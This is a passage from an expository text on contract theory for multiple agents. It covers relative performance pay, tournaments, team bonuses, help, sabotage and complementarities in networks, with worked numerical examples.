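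Some linked schemes do worse. In a tournament that settles ties with a coin toss, an agent wins half the time if both work and 30% of the time if he alone shirks. The prize must therefore be 0.2/(0.5 − 0.3) = 1, and each agent's expected pay is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The tournament costs more because one agent still gets the prize when both fail, even though failure is evidence of shirking.

Fleckinger and colleagues call the case in which the two ratios are equal a knife edge. Even a slight positive correlation makes it strictly best to pay an agent only for succeeding while the colleague fails, and a slight negative one makes it strictly best to pay only for joint success. If the agents were risk-averse, a weak correlation would move the best contract only a little away from separate pay, because tying pay closely to a weak signal would expose them to a lot of noise.

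The tie also depends on which equilibrium the agents play. Under the bonus of 0.625 for joint success, suppose Anna expects Ben to shirk. Working then gives her 0.32 × 0.625 − 0.2 = 0, and shirking gives her 0.16 × 0.625 = 0.1, so she shirks. Ben does the same if he expects her to shirk. The principal could prevent this by raising Anna's bonus to just above 1.25, so that she works whatever she expects of Ben, but this doubles her expected pay to 0.8. With separate pay, a bonus just above 0.5 makes each agent work whatever the other does. Mookherjee ends his paper by discussing the problems with assuming that agents will play the equilibrium the principal intends.

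### What the theorem takes for granted

Paying agents separately also requires a large enough budget. With separate bonuses of 0.5, the principal needs 1 in case both agents succeed, so she cannot promise them if she has only 0.9. She could instead pay each agent 0.45 if both succeed and pay 0.7 to an agent who succeeds alone. This gives each agent just enough incentive to work, costs 0.4 per agent on average and never exceeds her budget. *Multi-agent contract design with a budget* (2024) studies this kind of problem, in which separate contracts would be optimal for independent agents but the principal cannot afford them.

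A risk-averse principal would have another reason to link the agents' pay, because she would want to share the risk in her total profit with them. If Ben succeeded, she would be richer, and it would be efficient to pass some of the gain to Anna, even though Ben's success is not evidence of Anna's effort.

The proof also assumes that an agent's utility is the utility of his wage minus the cost of his effort, so he dislikes income risk equally whether he works or shirks. If he disliked risk more when shirking, making his pay partly random could help deter shirking, and tying his pay to a colleague's result could add that randomness.

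The theorem's other premises matter more in the debate over group pay. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), an earlier version of Kambhampati's paper, writes independence as two equations, which correspond to the first two of the seven premises tested below. The first five roughly match the categories Fleckinger and colleagues use for the known reasons to link pay.

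1. **No technological link.** One agent's action does not change the distribution of the other's output.
2. **No common shock.** With the actions fixed, one agent's output does not help to predict the other's.
3. **Agents care only about their own pay and effort.** If Anna minded earning less than Ben, or enjoyed seeing him do well, a wage that was safe in money could still leave her satisfaction dependent on his result.
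4. **Agents act separately, and only once.** The proof holds Ben's action fixed while Anna considers changing hers. This would be wrong if they could agree on their efforts, or if Ben could respond to hers the next time they worked together.
5. **The principal's promises are enforced, and she has no hidden action of her own.** Otherwise she might underreport an agent's results to avoid paying a bonus, or neglect her own part of the work.
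6. **Using performance data is free.** The principal can base each wage on detailed individual results at no cost. Li and Yang instead make her pay for processing them.
7. **The principal knows what actions are available.** The old and new contracts are equivalent when the other agent behaves as she intended. If both agents have some way of shirking that she has not thought of, the two contracts can cost her different amounts. Kambhampati drops this premise while keeping the agents independent.

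## Common productivity shocks and pay by comparison

Suppose Anna and Ben now sell in neighbouring districts, so that a slump in the regional economy hurts them both. Neither can influence the other's sales, so there is still no technological link. However, the theorem's second premise no longer holds, because Ben's results help to predict Anna's even when neither changes effort. Anna's output is

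y₁ = a₁ + η + ε₁,

where a₁ is her effort, η is a shock that affects both agents and ε₁ is luck of her own. Ben's output is y₂ = a₂ + η + ε₂. The manager sees the two outputs but not the terms that make them up.

If Anna sells little in March, she may have been idle, or the region may have been in a slump. The manager can use Ben's sales to judge which is more likely. Because the manager designed Ben's contract, she knows how hard he works under it, and subtracting his effort a₂ from his output leaves η + ε₂, a noisy measure of the shock. If Ben also sold little, there was probably a slump, and Anna's low sales are only weak evidence of idleness. If he sold a lot, a slump is a less likely explanation. Anna's pay should therefore fall as Ben's sales rise, holding her own sales fixed, which is relative performance evaluation (RPE). Like the failed component in Holmström's repairman example,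 Ben's sales provide information about Anna's luck but do not depend on her effort.

Regulators apply the same reasoning to companies. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of Ofwat, the British water regulator, which uses econometric models to benchmark each utility's price cap.

### When the group average is enough

Holmström (1982) showed that the group's mean output is a sufficient statistic for the common shock, whether the shock adds to output or multiplies it, as Green and Stokey (1983) explain in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*. Each agent's pay can then depend on only the agent's own output and the group's mean. If Anna is one of ten salespeople in a region, for example, her pay need not depend separately on each of the other nine results.

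Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives* (1983), state the result for normally distributed shocks and individual noise with known variances. After the manager subtracts expected effort, each colleague's output is a measurement of η with an independent error. If the errors are equally large on average, the mean of the measurements contains all the information they give about η. The remaining differences between colleagues reflect only their own luck, which has nothing to do with Anna. If some districts were noisier than others, the manager would have to give them less weight in the average.

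Nalebuff and Stiglitz compare paying agents who face a common productivity shock to marking a test of unknown difficulty. In a large class, the average score shows how hard the test was, so a teacher can judge each student by their own score and the average. As the group of agents grows, their average output becomes as good as a direct observation of the shock.

### The linear contract for two agents

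To find out how much weight Ben's sales should get, it helps to restrict the manager to contracts that are linear in output:

w₁ = z + v·y₁ + u·y₂.

*Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh 1991) uses a model of this kind, taken from Holmström and Milgrom. The random terms are normal and the agents have constant absolute risk aversion r, so an agent values a risky income at its average minus r/2 times its variance. Let both outputs have variance σ² and correlation ρ, and let effort a cost the agent a²/2.

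Anna works until the extra pay from another unit of effort, v, equals its extra cost, a₁. She therefore chooses a₁ = v, whatever u is. This leaves the manager free to choose u purely to reduce Anna's risk. The variance of her pay is

σ²(v² + u² + 2ρuv),

which is smallest when u = −ρv. The weight on Ben's output is thus minus the correlation times the weight on her own. Substituting it back gives a variance of v²σ²(1 − ρ²), so the comparison reduces the risk in Anna's pay by the factor 1 − ρ² for any given incentive. If the outputs have different standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best weight is −ρ(σ₁/σ₂)v, a formula that also appears in *moral hazard*, a set of lecture notes on contract theory.

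Less risk makes incentives cheaper, so the manager should also raise v. The surplus from Anna's work is her effort, minus its cost, minus the cost of her risk:

v − v²/2 − (r/2)·v²σ²(1 − ρ²).

It is largest at v = 1/[1 + rσ²(1 − ρ²)].

Suppose that η and each agent's own noise both have variance 1, and that r = 1. Output then has variance 2, half of which comes from the shared shock, so ρ = 1/2. Under separate pay, the best v is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. With the comparison, it is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the weight on Ben's sales is −0.2. The surplus per agent rises from 1/6 to 1/5. Anna's pay becomes slightly riskier, with a variance of 0.24 instead of 0.22, because the comparison reduces the risk at any given v and the manager responds by raising v.

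In a group of n such agents, agent i's best contract is a fixed salary plus v[(1 + 1/n)yᵢ − ȳ], where ȳ is the group's average output. This is an example of Holmström's result, since the other agents' outputs matter only through ȳ. The best v is n/(2n + 1), which is 0.48 for ten agents. As the group grows, it approaches 1/2, the value a manager would choose if they could observe η directly.

The manager can put too much weight on the comparison. If she paid Anna for the full difference y₁ − y₂, the shock would cancel, but Ben's luck would affect Anna's pay as much as her own luck does. The difference has a variance of 2, the same as Anna's output, so this scheme would be no better than separate pay. Nalebuff and Stiglitz describe the same trade-off in their model, where paying for the difference between two outputs removes the common uncertainty but adds a second agent's noise. In the additive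 model used here, paying for the full difference beats separate pay only if the shock has a larger variance than each agent's own luck.

If the correlation is negative, u = −ρv is positive, and Anna's pay should rise with Ben's sales. The correlation might be negative if the region had a fixed number of customers who moved between the two districts. When Anna was unlucky, Ben would tend to be lucky, so a share in his sales would insure her. The factor 1 − ρ² is the same for correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, so tying Anna's pay to Ben's sales reduces her risk equally in both cases.

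### Correlated successes in the running example

In the running example, each agent can only succeed or fail, so the shock has to affect the probability of success. Suppose the market is good half the time and bad the other half, and the agents choose their efforts before they know which it is. In a good market, an agent succeeds for certain if he works and with probability 0.6 if he shirks. In a bad market, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Averaged over the two markets, the probability of success is still 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks.

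If both agents work, both succeed with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.68, compared with 0.64 when their results are independent. Fleckinger and colleagues call this difference γ, and here it is 0.04 whether or not the agents work. A positive γ raises the probability that both succeed and the probability that both fail by γ each, and lowers the probability of each of the two outcomes in which only one agent succeeds by γ.

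The agents are risk-neutral and wages cannot fall below zero. The table gives each agent's expected pay when the principal uses the smallest bonus that makes both of them work.

| What earns the bonus | Bonus | γ = −0.04 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeding while the colleague fails (RPE) | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Succeeding (IPE) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Succeeding together (JPE) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.425 |
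| Winning a tournament | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bonuses do not depend on γ. An agent's incentive to work comes from how much his effort raises his chance of a bonus, and γ changes that chance by the same amount whether he works or shirks. It only changes how often the principal pays. At γ = 0.04, a working agent succeeds alone 12% of the time instead of 16%, so the bonus of 2.5 for succeeding alone costs 0.12 × 2.5 = 0.30 on average. He and his colleague both succeed 68% of the time, so the bonus of 0.625 for joint success costs 0.68 × 0.625 = 0.425 on average.

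With these probabilities, a colleague who works fails only in a bad market, so paying an agent for succeeding alone rewards him for succeeding then. Success is stronger evidence of effort in a bad market, where the likelihood ratio of working to shirking is 0.6/0.2 = 3, than in a good market, where it is 1/0.6 = 1.67.

If the principal could observe the market herself, she would not need the comparison. She could pay a bonus of 1 for success in a bad market and nothing otherwise. Both agents would still work, and the cost would be ½ × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30, the same as with the comparison. Rivalry between the agents is therefore useful only as a source of information about the market, which is what Holmström meant when he said that competition has no value of its own.

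The same arithmetic applies when the principal compares an agent with an outside benchmark, such as an index of the business cycle. *Endogenous Correlation and Moral Hazard* (Fleckinger and Kirkegaard, 2017) studies this case with risk-neutral agents and finds that inducing effort costs most when γ is zero. Correlation of either sign lowers the cost. For two agents, γ would be negative if good conditions for one were bad for the other. At γ = −0.04, the order in the table reverses and a team bonus is cheapest, at 0.375.

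The most familiar shocks, such as a recession or a change in fashion, push everyone's results in the same direction. They are a reason for paying people by comparison and make team bonuses harder to explain, including the joint pay of most of the salespeople Rees and colleagues studied.

Paying an agent only when he succeeds and his colleague fails also avoids a weakness of the team bonus. An agent who expects his colleague to shirk still gains from working, because working raises his chance of being the only one to succeed from 0.20 to 0.44. But each agent nets only 0.10 when both work and would get 0.50 if both shirked, so they have a strong reason to collude.

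Risk-averse agents should get a less extreme contract. Fleckinger and colleagues show that, when γ is positive, the best wages follow the order

w(H, L) > w(H, H) > w(L, L) > w(L, H).

At γ = 0.04, the agent from the last section whose utility is the square root of his wage gets 1.74 if only he succeeds, 1.65 if both agents succeed, 1.05 if both fail and 0.53 if only he fails. Under separate pay he would get 1.69 for success and 0.64 for failure. His colleague's result changes his wage little when he succeeds, but when he fails he gets about twice as much if his colleague failed too. Pay by comparison lowers the principal's expected cost per agent only from 1.480 to 1.475.

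### Tournaments

A tournament is a cruder comparison because it uses only the order of the outputs. In the additive model, Anna wins if a₁ + η + ε₁ is greater than a₂ + η + ε₂. The common shock η cancels, but Ben's luck, ε₂, now affects Anna's pay as much as her own luck does.

Lazear and Rosen started the economic literature on tournaments with *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). As Green and Stokey summarise it, the paper compares three ways of paying two workers: a linear piece rate, a bonus for reaching a fixed standard, and a tournament. If the workers are risk-neutral, all three can lead to efficient effort, since they need no extra pay to bear all the risk. If they are risk-averse, the tournament does best when the shared shock is large relative to individual luck, but either the piece rate or the fixed standard does better when individual luck dominates.

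Green and Stokey extended the comparison to any number of identical, risk-averse agents and to separate contracts of any shape. They proved that without a common shock, the best separate contracts beat the best tournament unless the principal prefers not to give incentives. Like the proof in the last section, their proof replaces risky wages with safe ones.

If the common shock varies widely enough, the principal does better with a tournament than with separate contracts. As the shock becomes more variable, Anna's effort affects the distribution of her output less. Green and Stokey assume that money can bring an agent only a limited amount of utility, so eventually no separate contract can motivate her, and the principal's best separate contract is a flat wage. The shock doesn't affect the tournament because it cancels when the agents' outputs are compared. For the same reason, the principal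 can design a tournament without knowing how large the shock is likely to be, or what the agents know about it.

In large groups, even a modest common shock makes a tournament better than individual contracts. If Anna finishes ahead of 80% of a thousand salespeople, the principal can infer quite precisely how much she produced net of the shock. Green and Stokey show that, as the number of agents grows, a tournament with many prizes comes to do as well as the best contracts a principal could offer if the shock were observable. In their model, the shock adds to output without changing what a unit of effort produces. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that, when a shock does change the return to effort, a tournament in general cannot replicate a non-linear individual contract, even with many prizes.

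#### When a tournament does worse

A positive correlation is not enough to justify a tournament. In the running example, the tournament costs 0.50 per agent at every value of γ in the table, whereas separate bonuses cost 0.40. The tournament cancels out the common shock, but the principal still has to pay the prize when both agents fail. A bonus paid only when one agent succeeds and the other fails avoids that payment, so it costs only 0.30 at γ = 0.04.

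Fleckinger and colleagues find that, in this model, a tournament beats separate bonuses only if the principal makes enough mistakes about absolute performance. They suppose that, when both agents have failed, she records two successes with probability β. Separate bonuses then reward failure, while the tournament is unaffected because she tosses a coin in either case. The tournament is cheaper if

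β/(1 − β) > (1 − p₁)/[(1 − p₁)² + γ],

where p₁ is the chance that a working agent succeeds. With p₁ = 0.8 and γ = 0.04, the right side is 2.5, so she would have to make this mistake more than 71% of the time. With independent results the figure is 83%. Green and Stokey suggest a more practical reason for tournaments, which is that ranking people may be much easier than measuring what each one produced.

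Tournaments can also fail when there is too little luck. Take two risk-neutral workers for whom the efficient effort is 1 and effort costs a²/2, and suppose each one's own luck has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A little extra effort then raises a worker's chance of winning so much that a gap of about 0.35 between the winner's and the loser's pay is enough to deter small changes in effort from 1. But a worker who gives up entirely loses only half of that gap on average, about 0.18, and saves an effort cost of 0.5, so both working at 1 is not an equilibrium. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that this always happens when individual luck becomes small enough. With no luck at all, the workers randomise their efforts, and under the best such contest each gets 4/9 instead of the efficient 1/2. The loss is small with two workers, but as more contestants join, competition uses up the whole surplus.

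A single prize creates a similar problem in a large group, because each worker has little chance of winning it and so loses little by giving up. Nalebuff and Stiglitz therefore prefer a penalty for the worst performer, which a worker who gives up is very likely to incur. They also find that requiring a minimum winning margin usually helps. A small margin lowers the chance that anyone receives the prize, which reduces risk, but it barely changes the incentive to work harder.

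#### Adapting to conditions

Nalebuff and Stiglitz think the main attraction of contests is their flexibility. In their model the shock θ multiplies effort a, so output is θa + ε, and the workers learn θ before they choose a. When θ is high, effort produces more, so it is efficient to work harder. In a contest, the amount by which extra effort raises a worker's chance of winning is also proportional to θ, so he works harder. Under a piece rate, a risk-averse worker may increase his effort by less, or even reduce it, because he already earns more when θ is high and an extra dollar means less to him.

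A contest can produce the efficient pattern of effort among risk-averse workers but still leave welfare below the efficient level, because the prize exposes them to risk. That risk does not grow with the variation in the common shock θ, whereas the risk under a piece rate does, so contests are better than piece rates when θ varies enough.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz also find that a contest between two workers can beat the best linear piece rate even when the workers share no common shock. This is consistent with the theorem in the last section, since that theorem allows separate contracts of any shape. As they note, the example shows only that a linear piece rate can be far from the best separate contract.

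Nalebuff and Stiglitz are less enthusiastic about contests in their conclusion. If one worker is sure to lose, nobody has much reason to try, so contests work best among people of similar ability, or with a handicap like those in golf. Contestants have no reason to share information and may gain from sabotage. Firms seem to use competitive pay less than its theoretical advantages would suggest. Nalebuff and Stiglitz think the reason may lie in aspects of worker satisfaction that traditional economic models ignore, such as the work environment and how alike the members of a group are.

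### When exposure to the shock depends on effort

The discussion so far has assumed that a shared shock affects agents equally whether they work or shirk. *Correlation and relative performance evaluation* (Fleckinger, 2012) shows that if the shock's effect depends on effort, positive correlation between agents' outcomes need not favor competitive pay.

Suppose the company gives Anna and Ben a new sales script, which is equally likely to be good or bad. An agent who works learns the script, and succeeds for certain if it is good and with probability 0.6 if it is bad. An agent who shirks never opens it and succeeds with probability 0.4 either way. The average chances of success are still 0.8 and 0.4. If both agents work, γ is again 0.04, but it is zero if either shirks.

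Now a colleague's success makes an agent's own success better evidence of effort. If Ben works and succeeds, the script is probably good, and a good script helps Anna only if she has learned it. She succeeds together with Ben with probability 0.68 if she works and 0.32 if she shirks, a ratio of 2.125. She succeeds alone with probability 0.12 if she works and 0.08 if she shirks, a ratio of 1.5. With risk-neutral agents, the cheapest contract is a team bonus of 0.2/(0.68 − 0.32) = 0.56 for joint success. It costs 0.378 per agent, compared with 0.40 for separate bonuses and 0.60 for a bonus paid only when an agent succeeds alone.

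The manager could not learn from sales records which contract to use. When both agents work, their results have the same distribution in this example as in the earlier one with good and bad markets. Both succeed 68% of the time, each succeeds alone 12% of the time, and both fail 8% of the time. Yet RPE is best in the earlier example and JPE is best in this one, because the choice depends on how the results would be related if one agent shirked. With these chances of success, JPE is best whenever shirking by one agent would reduce a positive γ by more than half.

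In an earlier working paper, *On Multiagent Moral Hazard under Technological Uncertainty* (2007), Fleckinger describes correlation that rises with effort as a form of "informational complementarities". The agents' efforts together produce better evidence, even though neither agent's effort affects the other's output. He finds that, under limited liability, a higher correlation between agents who work tends to favour JPE in this case, the opposite of the usual rule. In the example, if the script mattered less, so that γ was 0.02 when both worked, the cost of the team bonus would rise from 0.378 to 0.388.

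If the agents are risk-averse, the best contract may combine the two kinds of group pay. With square-root utility, the best wages in the script example are

- 1.64 if both succeed,
- 1.57 if the agent succeeds alone,
- 1.26 if both fail,
- 0.55 if only the agent fails.

A colleague's success raises the agent's pay if the agent also succeeds, as under JPE. It lowers his pay if he fails, as under RPE, because it suggests that the script was good and that he had not learned it. Fleckinger interprets such mixed contracts as profit sharing combined with selective dismissal or promotion.

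Fleckinger and Kirkegaard consider an agent who chooses how strongly the shock affects her, such as the chief executive of a company that uses a lot of energy. If she has no influence over how much energy prices affect profits, the shareholders should remove the effect of those prices from her bonus. But if she can make the company less dependent on energy, or adapt its strategy when prices change, a bonus that shields her from energy prices gives her less reason to do so. The shareholders may then want her pay to depend less on outside benchmarks than the informativeness principle would suggest.

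## Technological links through complementary work, help and sabotage

Two people loading a truck together can lift crates that neither could lift alone, and the more one loader does, the more the other's effort is worth. Alchian and Demsetz had such work in mind in 1972 when they defined team production as using several inputs to make a product that is "not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource" (quoted by Fleckinger and colleagues). Holmström's orchard does not fit this definition, because a second crate would separate the two harvests. The loaders' work would remain inseparable even with a second truck, and this difficulty led Alchian and Demsetz to study the cost of metering each person's work.

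Team production in this sense differs from a technological link. The joint value of the engine and the gearbox in the earlier example is not a sum, yet their makers are not linked. If Anna's advertising brings Ben two extra customers a month, there is a link because her effort changes his results, even though total sales are still a sum. The theorem's first premise concerns measured results, so it fails only in the advertising case. The shocks to the two agents' results remain independent here.

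### Complements and substitutes

Suppose the principal wants both agents to work and is deciding what to pay Anna for. Let p₁ and p₀ be Anna's chances of success when she works and when she shirks, and let q₁ and q₀ be Ben's chances in the same two cases, with Ben working in both. Without a link, q₁ = q₀. The likelihood ratios of working to shirking are

(p₁/p₀) · (q₁/q₀) if both succeed, and

(p₁/p₀) · (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) if Anna succeeds and Ben fails.

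If Anna's effort helps Ben, q₁ is greater than q₀ and the first ratio is higher. His success then adds to the evidence from her own success that she worked. If her effort hurts him, his failure adds to that evidence instead. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that, with independent shocks, JPE is best when the agents' efforts are complements, RPE when they are substitutes, and IPE when neither agent's effort affects the other's result.

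In the running example, suppose an agent who works succeeds with probability 0.8 if his colleague also works and 0.7 if the colleague shirks. An agent who shirks succeeds with probability 0.4 in either case. If both work, both succeed 64% of the time. If Anna alone shirks, the probability of joint success falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. A bonus for joint success must therefore be at least 0.2/(0.64 − 0.28) = 0.556, and it costs 0.64 × 0.556 = 0.356 per agent. The separate bonus of 0.5 still costs 0.40. A bonus for succeeding while the colleague fails is a very poor incentive, because Anna earns it 16% of the time if she works and 12% if she shirks. This bonus would have to be at least 5, at an average cost of 0.80 per agent.

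The last column of the table covers the opposite link, as between two retailers who sell the same product. A working agent's probability of success then rises to 0.9 when his colleague shirks. The table gives each agent's expected pay under the smallest bonus that makes both work.

| What earns the bonus | Complements (0.7) | No link (0.8) | Substitutes (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeding together (JPE) | 0.356 | 0.40 | 0.457 |
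| Succeeding (IPE) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Succeeding while the colleague fails (RPE) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Winning a tournament | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Linking pay in the wrong direction can cost far more than linking it in the right direction saves. With complements, the team bonus costs 0.044 less than separate pay, while the bonus for succeeding alone costs 0.40 more. The difference is this large because failure is rare among agents who work. Anna's shirking lowers Ben's chance of success by an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.7, but raises his chance of failure by half, from 0.2 to 0.3. Separate pay costs the same in all three columns, so it is a safe choice for a principal who does not know how the two jobs interact.

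A risk-averse agent should get a milder version of the same contract. With complements and the square-root utility used earlier, the best wages are 1.69 if both succeed, 1.55 if only the agent succeeds, 0.83 if only the colleague succeeds and 0.33 if both fail. Pay is higher when the colleague succeeds, whether or not the agent does, so this is JPE throughout, unlike the mixed contract for the sales script. The expected wage is 1.476, compared with 1.480 under separate pay.

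#### Evidence or externality?

Fleckinger and colleagues also give a more familiar reason for the result, which is that a share in a colleague's success makes agents take into account the effect of their effort on others. This explanation is incomplete, because a higher individual bonus can do the same. Suppose each unit of Anna's effort adds 1 to her own sales and 0.25 to Ben's, and that she is risk-neutral and able to bear losses. A commission of 1.25 per unit of her own sales makes her work exactly as hard as is efficient, even though her pay doesn't depend on Ben's sales. Linking their pay becomes worthwhile only when separate incentives are costly, because of a wage floor or risk aversion. Ben's sales then help because they provide further evidence of Anna's effort.

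The commission works because a single action affects both results. If Anna can choose separately how much to sell and how much to advertise for Ben, no commission on her own sales will make her advertise for him.

#### When one agent expects the other to shirk

Complementary work also weakens an advantage of separate pay. When the agents were independent, a bonus just above 0.5 made each agent work whatever the other did. Now an agent who expects his colleague to shirk raises his chance of success only from 0.4 to 0.7 by working. With a bonus of 0.5, working adds 0.15 to his expected pay, less than his effort cost of 0.2, so both agents shirking is also an equilibrium. Ruling this out would require a separate bonus above 0.667, at an expected cost of 0.533 per agent.

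The team bonus of 0.556 is even more fragile. If the colleague shirks, working raises the chance of joint success only from 16% to 28%, which adds 0.067 to the agent's expected pay. The cheapest contract under which each agent is willing to work whatever the other does pays 0.467 for joint success and 0.80 for succeeding alone. It costs 0.427 per agent and is RPE by the definitions used here, even though the efforts are complements. The bonus for succeeding alone gives an agent a reason to work when he expects his colleague to fail. The rule that complements call for JPE therefore assumes that each agent can count on the other to work.

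### Help

Salespeople can choose whether to pass on a lead, and engineers whether to look over a colleague's drawings. Itoh studied such choices in his 1991 paper *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*. In his model, each agent chooses how much effort to put into his own task and how much help to give his colleague, and the principal sees the result of each task. If each agent is paid only for his own result, nobody helps, because helping gains him nothing. The way the principal pays the agents therefore also affects how they divide the work.

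In Itoh's analysis, whether help is worth paying for depends on how an agent feels about dividing his effort between two tasks and how the recipient of his help responds. If a little help is no trouble, say because it makes a change from the agent's own work, some help is usually worth paying for. If he is already tired and cares only about his total effort, even the first minute of help is a burden. Help strengthens the recipient's incentives if he works harder because it makes his effort more productive, but the principal loses some of the benefit if he eases off.

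Itoh finds that the principal wants either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork, never just a little help. The linear contract from the last section can show why. Let Anna add h to Ben's output at a cost to herself of f·h + h²/2, where f is her marginal cost of helping when h is zero. Her pay puts weight v on her own output and u on Ben's. She gives no help unless u exceeds f, in which case she gives h = u − f. But any positive u makes her pay vary with Ben's luck, and the principal must compensate her for that risk even when u is too small to make her help.

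Let each output have a variance of 1, with no common shock, and let r = 1. The best weight on Anna's own output is then 1/2. If she is to help at all, the best weight on Ben's output is also 1/2, whatever f is, and she gives him 1/2 − f. The gain compared with no help is

1/4 − f + f²/2,

which is positive only if f is below about 0.29. As f rises from zero to that level, the best amount of help falls from 0.5 to 0.21, and then it drops straight to zero. Anna's best contract changes just as suddenly, from a half share in the output of both agents to a half share in her own output alone.

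Help gives a stronger case for team pay than complementary effort does. In the running example, separate bonuses could also induce effort, and the team bonus only lowered the cost of inducing it. Separate pay cannot induce help, however large the bonuses, unless the principal can observe help directly and pay for it. But if individual luck is large enough or help is burdensome enough, she should still forgo help and pay the agents separately.

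### Sabotage

When Anna's pay depends on how she compares with Ben, she gains if he does badly, so she may try to hinder him. Lazear studied this problem in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). In their survey *Sabotage in Contests* (2015), Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Lazear and Dye (1984) with introducing destructive behaviour into the economics of contests. Lazear defines sabotage as any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output, so withholding information can qualify. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a Microsoft engineer's account of colleagues who were ranked against one another and withheld information to keep each other from getting ahead.

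Personnel managers often say that fairly equal pay prevents conflict among workers. Lazear points out that this is far from obvious, since equal pay may demoralise the better workers. He argues that some pay compression is efficient for a reason that does not depend on morale. When workers are rewarded by comparison with each other, a smaller gap between winner and loser gives them less reason to harm one another.

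A small model shows how large the effect can be. Two risk-neutral workers compete for a prize. Each produces his own effort a, minus the damage s that his rival does to him, plus luck. Effort costs a²/2 and sabotage costs k·s²/2, where a higher k makes sabotage more expensive. A unit of damage to the rival improves a worker's chance of winning exactly as much as a unit of extra output. If the prize gap makes a one-unit lead worth t to him, he chooses a = t and s = t/k, provided there is enough luck for such an equilibrium to exist. The surplus per worker is then

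t(1 − 1/k) − (t²/2)(1 + 1/k).

Without sabotage, the best prize gap would make t equal to 1, and each worker would produce a surplus of 1/2. If sabotage is possible and k is 3, the same gap leads each worker to destroy a third of what his rival produces. Output net of damage is then 2/3 per worker, and the total cost of effort and sabotage is also 2/3, so there is no surplus. Halving the prize gap is best, but it raises the surplus only to 1/6. If sabotage costs no more than effort, there should be no prize. With no common shock, separate piece rates would achieve the full surplus of 1/2 and give workers no reason to sabotage each other.

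Milder forms of comparison reduce the temptation to sabotage. In the two-agent contract from the last section, Anna's pay rises by 0.4 for each extra unit she sells and by only 0.2 for each unit Ben loses. If she belongs to a group of ten, the weight on each colleague's output is about −0.05, so she gains little by undermining any one of them. But if she withholds a tip that would have helped all nine, her pay still rises by 0.43 for each unit that each of them loses. Lazear notes that relative pay requires someone to choose the reference group. The possibility of sabotage is a reason to choose one whose members have little opportunity to harm each other.

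Chowdhury and Gürtler, reviewing the theoretical and empirical literature, find that most sabotage targets the most able contestant and that workers who expect sabotage put in less effort. The best candidates may also stay out of the contest. Companies rarely record sabotage, so the evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments and sport. An exception is Drago and Garvey's survey of Australian employees, which found that people help each other less when their own pay depends on relative performance. The survey covers withheld help rather than active harm, but the incentive is the same for both.

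When agents can help or sabotage each other, whether they appear technologically independent can depend on how they are paid. Two salespeople on separate commissions may have no effect on each other's sales because neither has a reason to help or hurt the other. A team bonus could prompt them to share leads, and a tournament could prompt them to poach each other's customers. A manager who sees unrelated results under separate pay therefore cannot conclude that the results would be unrelated under another contract.

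### Teams with a network of complementarities

With more than two people, one person's effort can affect others through a chain of colleagues. In *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026) work out who should get the strongest incentives in such a team. The principal can base pay only on the outcome of a joint project, such as its revenue, not on individual effort or output. Pay is therefore collective for the same reason as in Holmström's team model. The complementarities determine how the principal should divide incentive pay among the members, but the model does not address whether she would prefer separate pay if she could measure individual results.

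The members' efforts a₁, …, aₙ determine the team's performance Y, which nobody can write into a contract. A higher Y makes good outcomes more likely. If the project can only succeed or fail, the principal promises member i an amount τᵢ for success and nothing for failure. The members have a wage floor of zero and may be risk-averse. Dasaratha and colleagues show that, at the best contract, the product

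αᵢ · cᵢ · uᵢ′(τᵢ)

must be the same for every member who receives any incentive pay. Here αᵢ is the member's productivity, meaning the effect of a little more of his effort on Y while the others' efforts stay fixed. The last term is his marginal utility of money. The middle term, cᵢ, is his centrality, which measures how much Y rises in total when he gets a slightly stronger incentive, once everyone else has responded.

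To see where centrality comes from, suppose Carla plans the work that Anna and Ben carry out. A larger bonus makes her plan more carefully. Good plans make Anna's effort more productive, so Anna works harder although her own bonus is unchanged, and this may in turn encourage Ben. In a project that can only succeed or fail, with effort costs of a²/2, centrality adds up all these rounds:

c = α + αM + αM² + …, where Mᵢⱼ = P′(Y) · uᵢ(τᵢ) · Gᵢⱼ,

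provided that the responses die out. P′(Y) is the effect of performance on the chance of success, and Gᵢⱼ is the amount by which more effort from j raises the productivity of i's effort. This is the cross-effect that distinguishes team production from a sum of separate outputs. If two efforts are substitutes, Gᵢⱼ is negative and a harder-working colleague becomes a reason to ease off. The promised pay appears in M because a colleague with no stake in success won't respond to better plans.

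The product must be equal across members. If it were higher for Carla than for Ben, the principal could raise the team's performance at no extra cost by shifting a dollar of success pay from Ben to Carla. When members have the same risk-averse preferences, those with a higher product of productivity and centrality should therefore get more. If the project has many possible outcomes, the ranking of members' pay is the same in all of them, and each member gets more in outcomes that are stronger evidence of good performance, as in Holmström's equation for a single agent.

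In a numerical example with square-root utility, two team members are productive on their own and two others mainly make colleagues more productive. The first pair have twice the standalone productivity of the second but half the complementarity. When complementarities in the team are very weak, the first pair should earn about sixteen times as much as the second. At intermediate strength, the two pairs should earn roughly the same, and when complementarities are strong, the second pair should earn much more. Dasaratha and colleagues calculate that a principal who ignores large spillovers can lose most of the profit she could have made.

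Complementarity also tends to equalise pay. Suppose a standard production function gives one risk-neutral member twice the weight of another. If their efforts are easy to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, the first should get four times as much as the second. At an elasticity of 1 the ratio is 2, and at 1/2 it is about 1.4. In the limiting case, where performance depends only on the lowest effort, all members should get the same, because extra effort from one of them achieves nothing.

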